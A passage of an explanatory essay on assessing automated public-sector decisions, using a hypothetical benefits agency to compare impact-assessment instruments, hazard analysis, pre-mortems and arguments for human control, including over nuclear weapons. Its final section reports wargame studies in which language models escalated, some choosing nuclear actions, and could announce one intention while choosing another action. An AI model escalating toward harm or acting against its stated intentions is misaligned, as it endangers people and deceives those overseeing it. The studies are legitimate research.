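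For the benefits agency, that last question could change the whole project. If most overpayments come from people who forget to report a new job, monthly text reminders might recover more money than suspensions, without causing anyone to go hungry. Canada's questionnaire covers the reasons for automating, but a department can give poor reasons and still receive an impact level and a list of duties.

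Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) describes the February 2026 revision, in which Utrecht University simplified the tool, moved the guidance into a separate document and marked the questions that help an organisation comply with Article 27. The Dutch government still presents the tool as an aid to dialogue rather than a checklist, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. A caseworker who has dealt with suspended families will raise points that a project manager and a supplier might miss, and filling in the form will not replace her knowledge if she is not invited. Two teams could also discuss the same system and reach different conclusions, whereas Canada's questions always produce the same score from the same answers.

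### Keeping different harms apart

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, published another method, HUDERIA, in 2024. It is a four-stage assessment of an AI system's risks and impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessors first study the system and its setting to find out where the risks may lie and how much further work they justify. They then identify and consult the people the system could affect. Third, they judge how severe and how probable each harm is, and fourth, they plan how to prevent or repair it. They return to the earlier stages when the system or its setting changes.

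Severity has three parts. Scale is how badly a harm affects a person, scope is how many people it affects, and reversibility is how fully they can be restored to their earlier position. Assessors consider these separately for each harm so that a combined total does not hide a serious harm to a few people.

For example, if one in a thousand wrongly suspended recipients were evicted because they could not pay the rent, the agency's 49,500 false positives would lead to about 50 evictions.

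| Harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money arrives late | Moderate | 49,500 people | High, if the agency repays them quickly |
| Eviction | Severe | About 50 people | Low |

Fast repayment deals with most of the first harm but comes too late to prevent evictions, so the agency might have to keep paying part of the benefit until an official has looked at the case.

When software handles a million people, many harms that are rare for each person become practically certain to happen to someone, so an assessor has to be clear about whether a probability refers to one person or to the whole scheme. The chance that any particular false positive leads to an eviction is only 0.1%, which an assessor might reasonably call "unlikely". But the system makes 49,500 such mistakes, so it is practically certain to cause at least one eviction. An assessment that multiplies severity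 by 0.1% would make the risk look tiny.

HUDERIA is voluntary guidance from the Council of Europe, and following it takes a lot of time, especially for consultation. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that studies automated decisions, suggests saving effort for the systems that need it. Its *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector*, which grew out of a study for the Swiss canton of Zurich, begins with a short triage. The authority has to write a full transparency report only if the triage reveals enough risk. AlgorithmWatch revised the tool in December 2025.

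If its questions are poor, a triage can pass systems that it should not, and those systems then get no closer look. Canada's Level I has the same weakness. Governments still need some form of triage because they cannot consult the public about every spreadsheet.

### A signature in Washington

American federal agencies work under the Executive Office of the President's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025). It mainly aims to increase their use of AI, and it directs them to remove bureaucratic obstacles. But it also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services.

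There are seven practices. Before launch, the agency must test the system under conditions that reflect its real use and complete an impact assessment. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it and train its operators. It must also arrange suitable human oversight, offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and take account of public feedback.

The impact assessment requires the agency to compare the system's expected benefits with its existing process, and to consider the effects of *not* using AI as well as of using it. Advocates of automation such as Coglianese and Lai would welcome this, because it lets the agency count the harm its own officials do. The agency must also describe the data, estimate the costs and set dates for reassessment.

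Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who must sign to accept the risk. The signature may be the most useful part of the procedure. When the benefits agency's system has wrongly suspended 49,500 honest people, the file will name an official who knew that figure and accepted it. A Canadian deputy head who approves a system takes on a similar responsibility, but Canada also lets outsiders read the assessment. The American memorandum does not require agencies to publish theirs, and the reviewer works for the same agency as the official who signs.

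An agency that cannot make a high-impact system comply with the seven practices must stop using it. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

Homeland Security could argue that the memorandum does not cover ATLAS, because an officer's review, not a flag from ATLAS, is the principal basis for any decision about a person's citizenship. The memorandum also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would not have covered Australia's Robodebt formula. Canada's directive probably would have, because the formula replaced an official's judgment about what somebody had earned. The United States and Canada therefore disagree about whether the danger lies in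 the technology or in the decision. Robodebt is a strong argument for Canada's answer, because the sophistication of the formula made no difference to the people who received false debts.

The US and Canada also treat pilots differently. A US agency can run a pilot without the minimum practices if it keeps the pilot small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency should still follow the practices where it can and let people opt out. Canada applies its directive to a pilot as soon as the results affect real clients.

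At the benefits agency's error rate, a pilot with 20,000 recipients would wrongly suspend about 990 honest people. Canada's rule, which applies once somebody could lose money, therefore seems better than the American exemption. The exemption is supported by a fair argument, that agencies learn a great deal from small trials and may never run them if each one needs a full assessment first. But the agency could learn much of the same from a shadow run, in which the system processes live cases while officials go on deciding without seeing its output, and Canada's rule doesn't cover shadow runs.

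### Who can refuse

An assessment is more than a description if somebody can use it to stop a launch. The instruments differ widely on this.

| Instrument | Who assesses | Does the public see the result? | Can it end in "do not deploy"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's tool | The department, with outside reviewers from Level II | Yes, before launch | Yes, if the deputy head (Level III) or Treasury Board (Level IV) refuses approval |
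| EU, Article 27 | The organisation that will use the system | A summary, for most public bodies | Only if the organisation decides to stop |
| HUDERIA | Whoever adopts the method, with the people affected | The method does not force publication | Only if its users decide to stop |
| Dutch IAMA | A team inside the organisation | The tool does not force publication | Only if the organisation decides to stop |
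| US memorandum | The agency, with an internal reviewer | Mostly no, apart from summaries of waivers | Yes, if the system does not comply or the agency cannot mitigate the risks |

If a system gets the maximum score of 169 on Canada's questionnaire, the proposal goes to the Treasury Board, which can still approve it and whose members might want the savings. The US memorandum has the firmest requirement to stop, but each agency judges its own compliance. In each case people inside government make the final decision, and often they are the people who proposed the system. Better forms can have only a limited effect on whether they ever refuse one.

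A form is also poorly suited to finding harms that nobody has thought of. The benefits agency can answer all 65 of Canada's questions honestly, or list every harm it knows of for Article 27, and still miss the families who stop claiming because a neighbour lost her benefit. HUDERIA comes closest to solving this problem, because its assessors have to talk to the people affected, and one of them might mention this effect.

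## How assessors look for effects nobody intended

To find harms that no questionnaire covers, the benefits agency can borrow techniques from aircraft safety, project management and futures research. These techniques uncover different kinds of effect, and researchers have tested some far more than others.

### Following the controls

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that software mostly causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a setting where that is unsafe. Australia's Robodebt formula fits this description, since it averaged people's incomes just as its designers wanted. Safety engineers used to trace most accidents to a failure, such as a stuck valve or an operator's slip, and the damage that spread from it. Leveson thinks this approach misses much of what goes wrong with software, so she treats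 safety as a problem of control. Somebody must have the power and the accurate information needed to keep the whole organisation out of dangerous states.

Her method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), has four steps, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in their *STPA Handbook*. Analysts begin by listing losses, the outcomes people want to avoid, and hazards, the states of the system that can lead to them. For the agency, one loss would be that a family entitled to a benefit cannot pay its rent, and the hazard would be that the agency is withholding money from someone entitled to it. "The model is inaccurate" is only one possible cause of that hazard, and analysts who list it as the hazard itself will overlook the other causes. Analysts then turn each hazard into a requirement. In this case, the agency must pay everyone who is entitled, and if it fails to, it must notice and restore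 the money before the rent is due.

Assessors next draw a diagram of who controls what, with the highest authority at the top. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. At the agency, a director sets how suspicious a case must look before the software flags it, an official confirms the suspension, and the payments office stops the money. Recipients complain to an appeals office, which can restore a payment but does not report to the director. Drawing the diagram can reveal a problem before any further analysis. The appeals staff hear about errors all day but cannot change the threshold to reduce them, and the director who could change it never hears about the errors.

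Analysts then ask how each command could do harm. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways, and the table applies them to "suspend payment".

| How the command goes wrong | Example | Effect on the accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The agency suspends an honest recipient | Counts as an error |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A fraudster goes on collecting | Counts as an error |
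| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The money stops two days before rent is due, and the warning letter arrives a week later | None |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A man hid a job and lost his benefit; he has since lost the job, but the suspension continues | Counts as a success |

The last row could involve many people. Suppose a quarter of the 8,000 people whom the agency rightly suspends become entitled again after one month, but the agency resumes payment only after three months. Then 2,000 people each lose two months of payments they are legally owed. A more accurate model would not help them, because the software was right to flag them for suspension.

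In the final step, analysts work out how this could happen. Perhaps employers report departures only once a quarter, so the official's screen still shows the man as employed. He writes to explain, and the appeals office files his letter as a new claim. One remedy would be to let every suspension expire after 14 days unless an official renews it, which would require no change to the model.

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tried STPA on Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies rules that people have translated from the law and does not learn from data. The researchers drew a first diagram, based mainly on the city's public register of algorithms. Six people from the municipality, the ombudsman service and civil society organisations corrected the diagram in three-hour workshops,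 and the researchers did the rest of the analysis.

One of the researchers' scenarios starts with a concern among the ombudsman's staff that the official records Avola consults might be out of date. A caseworker who believes the software simply "implements the law" may not question its answer. If the applicant complains, the complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city's own fundamental rights assessment gave no error rate and called errors "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. A faulty rule could therefore produce the same wrong refusal repeatedly while each caseworker saw only a few odd complaints. The scenario is hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment. But they did find a missing feedback channel, which the city can add whether or not a faulty rule exists.

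The amount of work varies widely. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems. For a model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, they needed one meeting with the developers and a published paper. For software that doses insulin, one of them met two researchers every month for eight months. Starting early saves money because changing a finished system is expensive. Leveson adds that late in a project, pressure not to find serious problems can turn a safety review into a formality. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that analysts can still apply the method to a system already in use, so the agency could apply it to its existing manual process.

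Leveson herself writes that scientific evaluations of STPA and comparisons with older tools "are beginning". At the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, analysts who used STPA on a backup cooling system found every hazard scenario that several older methods had produced. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether STPA predicts real accidents, because an accident that all the methods miss would not appear in any of their results.

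STPA's results also depend on who chooses the losses. Everyone agrees that a plane should not crash, but Rismani and colleagues point out that people dispute what counts as harm from AI. If the agency's director lists overpayment as the only loss, the analysis will thoroughly cover how fraudsters might escape detection. The diagram could also easily omit the woman who stops claiming because her neighbour lost a benefit, since the agency has sent her no command.

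### Checking whether the idea can work

Before analysing a system in such detail, the agency could ask whether any software would do the job well enough. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for this. A mismatch is a gap between the performance a task requires and the performance developers can realistically expect. One of the paper's examples, an early idea close to the agency's plan, is software that would approve or deny benefits by inferring fraud from credit reports and social media.

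The researchers built the method on 774 cases. Of these, 261 involved harm, condensed from 478 found in incident databases and earlier research. The others were widely used applications, such as Siri, and case studies from industry. The researchers left out deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography, because they wanted cases where people used a system as intended and it still did harm. Five of them labelled possible causes for each case, then met weekly for a year to reduce the labels to seven grids of nine squares each.

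A team bases its main judgment on three grids. It compares the performance it expects with the minimum that would make the system useful, and with how severe the errors would be. It also compares the gap it expects between groups of people with how much such a gap would matter. The other four grids, which help to fill in these three, cover data quality, important facts missing from the data, how many errors users expect and will tolerate, and how easily staff could detect and correct a mistake.

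The agency's plan does badly because only about 14% of its flags would be correct and a wrongful suspension can make someone lose their home. Its data also record the fraud that investigators happened to find, and don't show why three claimants share an address. But the result depends on what the agency does with a flag. If it used the same software to choose whom to phone about undeclared income, a false positive would mean a ten-minute conversation for an honest person, and six staff could make all 57,500 calls in a year. Saxena and colleagues make a similar point about transcription, where a moderately good system is useful for voicemail but not for a court case.

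The exercise takes little more than a meeting, provided that people who know the software, the law and the recipients all come. It is good at catching ideas that were never going to work, but it cannot trace a side effect through an organisation as STPA can. The evidence for it comes from hindsight, because the researchers already knew which cases had ended in harm when they looked for causes. About 28 outside academics, data scientists and designers helped to refine the grids. Teams could test whether the grids predict harm by placing proposals on them before launch and checking a few years later which ones had done harm.

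### Assuming that the project has failed

Someone at that meeting may know of a serious problem and keep quiet. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the pre-mortem to make speaking up easier. In the version described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, including any they would normally think unwise to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the manager uses it to strengthen the plan.

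At the agency, the leader might say that a year has passed, the minister has apologised and the system is switched off. A clerk might write that the first suspensions went out just before Christmas, when the appeals office was closed. An engineer might write that the employment records are always six weeks late, which everyone in her team knows but no one has told the director. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing planning software for the military, and a man who had said nothing at a long kickoff meeting pointed out during the exercise that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. Its developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

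Collins reports in *The premortem* that participants in a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington produced about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. Klein cites this study for his claim that the technique improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%, but the researchers did not judge whether the reasons were any good. Collins also describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues, in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for a flu epidemic. The pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. That is useful if they had been overconfident, but it does not show that they had spotted the right problems.

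The best evidence for the pre-mortem comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins reports. They gave 101 experienced managers and engineers a plan, based on a real project, to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks, using either a pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming. Expert judges, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and were better at naming the serious problems that the real project's planners had missed.

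This is close to what the agency would want to know, since the experimenters compared the teams' answers with real events. But 101 people make at most 25 teams, all working on one engineering problem. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the same comparison, Gallop (2018) reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it was not better on every measure.

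*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), a conference poster, covers four studies with 2,345 participants. People who did a pre-mortem on their own predictions or goals became less confident, but they tended to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely than others to do anything to improve their results. The participants were individuals predicting basketball games or setting health goals, so a project team might behave differently. Still, the agency's managers could easily blame a hostile press or a change in the law. The leader could guard against this by asking everyone to name at least one decision by somebody in the room that could have caused the failure.

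### Stories from people outside the office

A pre-mortem draws on what its participants already know, and perhaps none of them has ever had a benefit stopped. Scenario-writing is one way to learn from people who have. The assessor describes the planned system in plain language and asks each participant for a short story set a few years after its launch. The assessor then sorts the stories by theme and looks for effects missing from the assessor's own list. The stories have to be plausible, and they should cover many different futures. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) used the method in *Anticipating Impacts* to explore how generative AI might affect the news. They stress that scenario-writing does not try to predict the future, because they consider that impossible.

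A recipient might write about a mother who hears that her neighbour's benefit has stopped. Her son has just found a weekend job. She isn't sure whether she has to declare it, is afraid to ring the agency and ask, and eventually gives up her claim. The agency's engineers probably wouldn't think of this, because their system does nothing to her.

The Dutch workshops give some idea of what outsiders add. The city's register mentioned only the municipal complaints procedure. Staff from civil society organisations added the data protection authority, the civil courts and the ombudsman, and asked whether the city's risk assessments still applied to the version of Avola now in use. The ombudsman's staff added the least to the diagram. One called it "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work, which starts with the person affected. Another noticed that the only human contact it showed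 was the meeting between citizen and caseworker. People who start with the person affected might contribute more through a story than through a diagram. All the outsiders were professionals, however, and no welfare recipient took part.

Recruiting recipients takes effort, and the agency should pay them for their time. The recipients most at risk of a wrongful suspension may also be the least willing to tell the agency about their lives, so a tenants' group or a food bank might be a better host.

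Later events can't easily disprove scenarios that are meant only to be plausible. Kieslich and colleagues mention an earlier project on how deepfakes might affect the 2020 US presidential election. Deepfakes played little visible part in that election, but this does not refute the scenarios, because their writers never claimed that the events would happen. An agency that wants something it can check has to turn a story into a measurement. For example, if frightened neighbours give up their claims, new applications should fall in streets where the system has suspended many people. The agency can record the number of applications before launch and watch for a drop.

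### Harm lists and populations made by machine

Language models can also write such stories at almost no cost. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) includes a prompt for generating a story of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, in which generative AI damages the news media. The story must not solve the problem or end with a lesson. These stories are used to evaluate how people perceive the effects of a regulation. The benefits agency could generate one story about its system as planned and another in which suspensions expire after 14 days, then ask recipients which future looks worse. It would learn what they fear and which safeguard reassures them. But these would be opinions about fiction, and recipients could be reassured by a safeguard that doesn't work.

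Other tools list possible harms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), whose title quotes a common excuse for skipping "responsible AI" work, describes tools that use language models to generate examples of harm for developers to reflect on. One of them, AHA!, writes short vignettes. An assessor can cover many cases by asking a model for harms from each combination of affected group and type of error. With ten groups, eight types of error and five harms for each combination, the model will produce 400 harms in minutes. An official who spends an hour checking each one will need ten working weeks, and may not reach the few that matter until near the end.

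A model that is given only a general description of the system is likely to list harms that people have already written about, such as bias against a minority. It has no information about local problems, such as this agency's employment records arriving six weeks late. It would be more likely to find the effects of such problems if the agency also gave it the procedures, the database manuals and a few hundred old complaint letters with the names removed.

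A fair test of such a list against history needs schemes whose problems came to light after the model's training ended. The training data probably includes accounts of Robodebt, for example, so a model given a description of the scheme as it stood before launch might list false debts from averaged incomes only by repeating those accounts. The test also needs judges who count false alarms as well as hits.

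Assessors use simulated populations to estimate how many people an effect would reach. A program creates many artificial recipients, with ages, incomes and households that match the real population, and applies the new policy to them. This works well where the rules are known. If the 49,500 wrongful suspensions all happen at once, one person in ten appeals, and the appeals office decides 500 cases a week, the last family will wait about ten weeks. The agency can simulate other staffing levels to see how the wait changes.

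Simulation works less well where the answer depends on how people react. Suppose each wrongly suspended person tells five other recipients, so that 247,500 people hear about it. If 1% of them give up their claims, 2,475 people lose their benefits without being suspended. If 10% do, 24,750 people lose them. The agency cannot use the simulation to find out which percentage is right, because the percentage is one of the inputs.

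In a newer version, a language model plays each artificial recipient. Assessors give it a profile, such as "widow, 61, two grandchildren at home", and ask what she would do after hearing about her neighbour. The model's answers replace the percentage that someone used to choose, but it is harder to see where they come from. The answers may match what real people say in surveys, but people often act differently from what they say, especially when they are frightened. The agency might do better to count, from its own records, how many neighbours stopped claiming after earlier crackdowns.

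## The case for keeping some powers in human hands

An agency that searches for side effects usually plans to delegate power to a machine if the results are good enough. Critics argue that no results would justify delegating certain powers. Their reasons differ, and the agency needs to know which reason it is dealing with, because an off switch may address only some of their objections.

### Machines too fast to stop

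The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, gave an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Programs that learned to play draughts had begun to beat the people who wrote them. Wiener worried that a machine might act so fast and irrevocably that its owners could not step in before it finished, so he argued that they had to be sure the purpose they gave it was the one they wanted. He imagined a machine that learns to wage war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules while the country is destroyed.

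The danger arises only when a machine has a badly stated purpose and people have too little time to intervene. "Recover as much overpaid money as possible" is a bad purpose for a benefits agency because it ignores whether recipients can pay their rent. But if each suspension of benefits takes effect only after 14 days, the recipient has time to object and an official has time to stop it.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the best-known draughts program, published a refutation in the same journal. He argued that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmers' instructions. This hardly answers Wiener's fear that the programmers would give the wrong instructions. A better reply is that people can usually choose how fast a machine acts. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and an agency can build in a similar pause. This reply fails where the machine is used for its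 speed. For example, a sailor who had to approve every shot from a Phalanx gun would often approve it too late.

### Decisions that take judgment

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that some tasks, such as those of judges and therapists, call for judgment, which people acquire by living a human life and which calculation cannot replace. He allowed that a computer might reach the correct verdict, but thought it would do so on grounds that no human being should accept.

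Testing a machine's accuracy cannot answer this objection. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reviewed Weizenbaum's book and called it moralistic and incoherent. He had a point about its vagueness, since Weizenbaum gives no clear way to tell which decisions need judgment. Checking a child's age needs none, and an official with nine minutes for each file has little chance to use judgment anyway. Officials' judgment also draws on their prejudices as well as their experience of life. An unsympathetic defendant might prefer a machine that ignores sympathy, as GPT-4o did in Posner and Saran's experiment.

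A narrower argument still holds, which is that a person should answer for a decision. A woman who loses her income can demand that an official explain himself. A careless official can feel ashamed or lose his job, but software can't. An agency could respect this by letting software grant benefits, as Estonia does with child benefits, while allowing only officials to refuse or stop them.

### The right to decide

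In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher accepts for the sake of argument that algorithms may decide well, but argues that good results do not make public decisions legitimate if the people affected cannot follow how the authorities reached them. Without that understanding, people cannot take part in the decision or contest it properly. Danaher considers ways to resist or adapt to such systems, but doubts that either approach would fully work.

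*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies an older argument against rule by experts to a hypothetical superintelligent authority. In that argument, the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows more therefore has the right to give orders. The paper adds an argument from Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. On this view, a perfectly benevolent machine would dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it.

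Rost discusses a possible reply from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People must be able to judge the authority's record, even if they don't understand its reasoning. Citizens might be unable to judge a superintelligence, as Rost points out, but they can judge a benefits system if the agency publishes how many suspensions it reversed on appeal and how long families waited.

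*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) also treats opacity as a defect in legitimacy, even when the output is accurate. But it does not require the agency to explain every calculation. The agency could publish stable principles for the system, send plain letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and offer a second review. If that is enough, the objection applies to secretive officials as well as secretive systems, but not to all software.

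### Whether people accept machine decisions

Danaher asks whether people *ought* to accept such decisions, which is separate from whether they do. Their answers depend heavily on what they are asked. The Pew Research Center surveyed 4,594 American adults in 2018, and 56% found it unacceptable to use a program that scores the risk of people up for parole. In nine studies published the same year, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in law, medicine and war. The dislike persisted when the outcome was good, though limiting the machine to advice reduced it somewhat.

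Other studies, by contrast, have found support for automated decisions. Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands, who often rated high-stakes automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, though that figure may reflect their opinion of politicians as much as of algorithms.

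*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports the most useful experiments for the agency. Participants thought human judges fairer than AI judges when everything else was equal. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing or gave a decision they could interpret, and in some comparisons it disappeared. The gap also depended more on how accurate and thorough people expected the judge to be than on distinctively human qualities. So the public seems less attached to human judges as such than Weizenbaum was. But participants in all these studies judged imaginary cases or general proposals, not a decision that had cost them a month's rent. A survey also can't settle what the agency owes the minority who object.

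### Seven flaws in predicting people

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, makes a more practical case. Predictive optimization is the use of machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight consequential systems to study. These include HireVue's software for rating job applicants, a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and COMPAS. Others score borrowers, patients and students. The researchers found that the same seven criticisms applied to all eight systems. The right-hand column shows what each criticism could mean for the benefits agency.

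| Flaw | Example at the agency |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | The software correctly predicts an overpayment that a text reminder would have prevented |
| The measured outcome is not the one that matters | The records mix fraud with honest mistakes |
| The training data do not match the people it judges | A model trained in cities goes nationwide |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Nobody's file shows that her partner will leave next month |
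| Technical fixes do not cure unequal treatment of groups | Equal error rates still leave disabled people less able to survive an error |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | If a tenth of the 57,500 people flagged appeal and each appeal takes three hours, the agency needs about ten more officials |
| People change their behaviour to suit the system | Organised fraudsters learn which answers avoid a flag |

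Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws are hard to fix by redesigning a system, and that developers should have to show that it is not harmful. One objection is that officials also make predictions, often with worse data. The Colorado trial is another reason not to reject every such tool, since children's injuries probably fell when social workers could see a predictive score. But the social workers still made the decisions, and a trial is the kind of evidence Wang and colleagues want from developers.

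The argument also doesn't fully apply to the agency, because an investigator can check whether somebody is committing fraud now, whereas nobody can check today whether a defendant will miss court in March. The agency can avoid part of the fourth flaw if it uses a flag to start an investigation, but not if it stops the money because of the flag alone.

### What the law reserves

France's 1978 data protection law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of his personality. Officials and private decision-makers could use such a profile, as long as it was not the sole basis for their decision.

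The weaker rule became the European model. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. A parliament can therefore pass a statute that lets the benefits agency automate suspensions.

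An agency could also evade the word "solely" by employing somebody to click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score asked how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, even though the lender could not explain it. The EU court left it to the German court to decide whether an exception applied.

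In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judges based their test on real rather than formal authority. If the agency's officials approve nearly every flag because they have no time to read the files, its system could fall under Article 22 even though a person signs each suspension. But the judges did not define "strongly", so an agency whose officials reject one flag in five could argue that its system falls outside the article.

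Critics of automation also often cite a February 2020 Dutch judgment on SyRI, a government system that could link 17 categories of personal data, from employment to debts, to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups and others sued. The government would not disclose the risk indicators, partly because people might adapt their behaviour to them. The District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It found that the system was too opaque for anyone to verify and that there were too few safeguards to justify the intrusion.

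The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, and it did not decide whether SyRI broke Article 22. It therefore did not hold that only people may decide whom to suspect. It might have allowed a more open system that used less data. The ruling supports Danaher's worry about opacity much better than it supports Weizenbaum's claim about judgment.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments most readily promise to keep the power to start a nuclear war in human hands. Supporters of this promise usually cite the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered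 the warnings.

Petrov knew what a first strike would look like, which the system did not take into account. That is a good argument for having such a person in the chain, but weaker evidence that he prevented a war, because he had no power to launch anything and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. He later said he had been far from certain of his judgment.

One famous success is also weak evidence of how people usually perform. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes believed that an Iranian airliner was diving towards them and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

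Presidents Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries. Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made some such commitment.

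War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the Chinese and American accounts of Xi's meeting with Donald Trump in September 2026. The Chinese account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account announced a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither has any means of enforcement or verification. The two sides also may not mean the same thing by control. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition, so that neither country can use the same words to justify a different degree of autonomy. He also wants to bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

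A promise that humans will make the final decision does not rule out machines preparing it. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the US National Security Council, describes the 2024 agreement as only a starting point, because AI could be used in early warning and targeting. If software warns a president that missiles are ten minutes away and recommends a response, the president keeps formal authority but may have little real control over the decision.

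War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) therefore proposes a different rule. Governments would set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, as regulators do for accidents at nuclear power stations, and judge the whole command system, including its human operators, against it. An advocate of delegation could accept that rule, since it would permit automation that made an accident less likely.

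The probability of an accidental launch is hard to measure. History doesn't help, because even if the chance had been 3.7% every year, the world would have had a 5% chance of getting through 80 years without one. Engineers can estimate how often sensors fail and combine those estimates, but they have no comparable figure for how an adversary or a frightened crew will behave.

### Language models in simulated crises

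Researchers have studied machine advice by having language models play out crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios. In each run, a single model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, and each country chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation.

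Nuclear actions made up between 0 and 0.2% of all actions for the four models with safety training, and about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without it. For GPT-3.5, the 0.2% rate amounted to an average of 1.2 nuclear actions in each simulated fortnight, in a scenario that began without any conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none. These models date from 2023, and Rivera and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept whose results may depend on the prompts.

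*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved simultaneously. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one.

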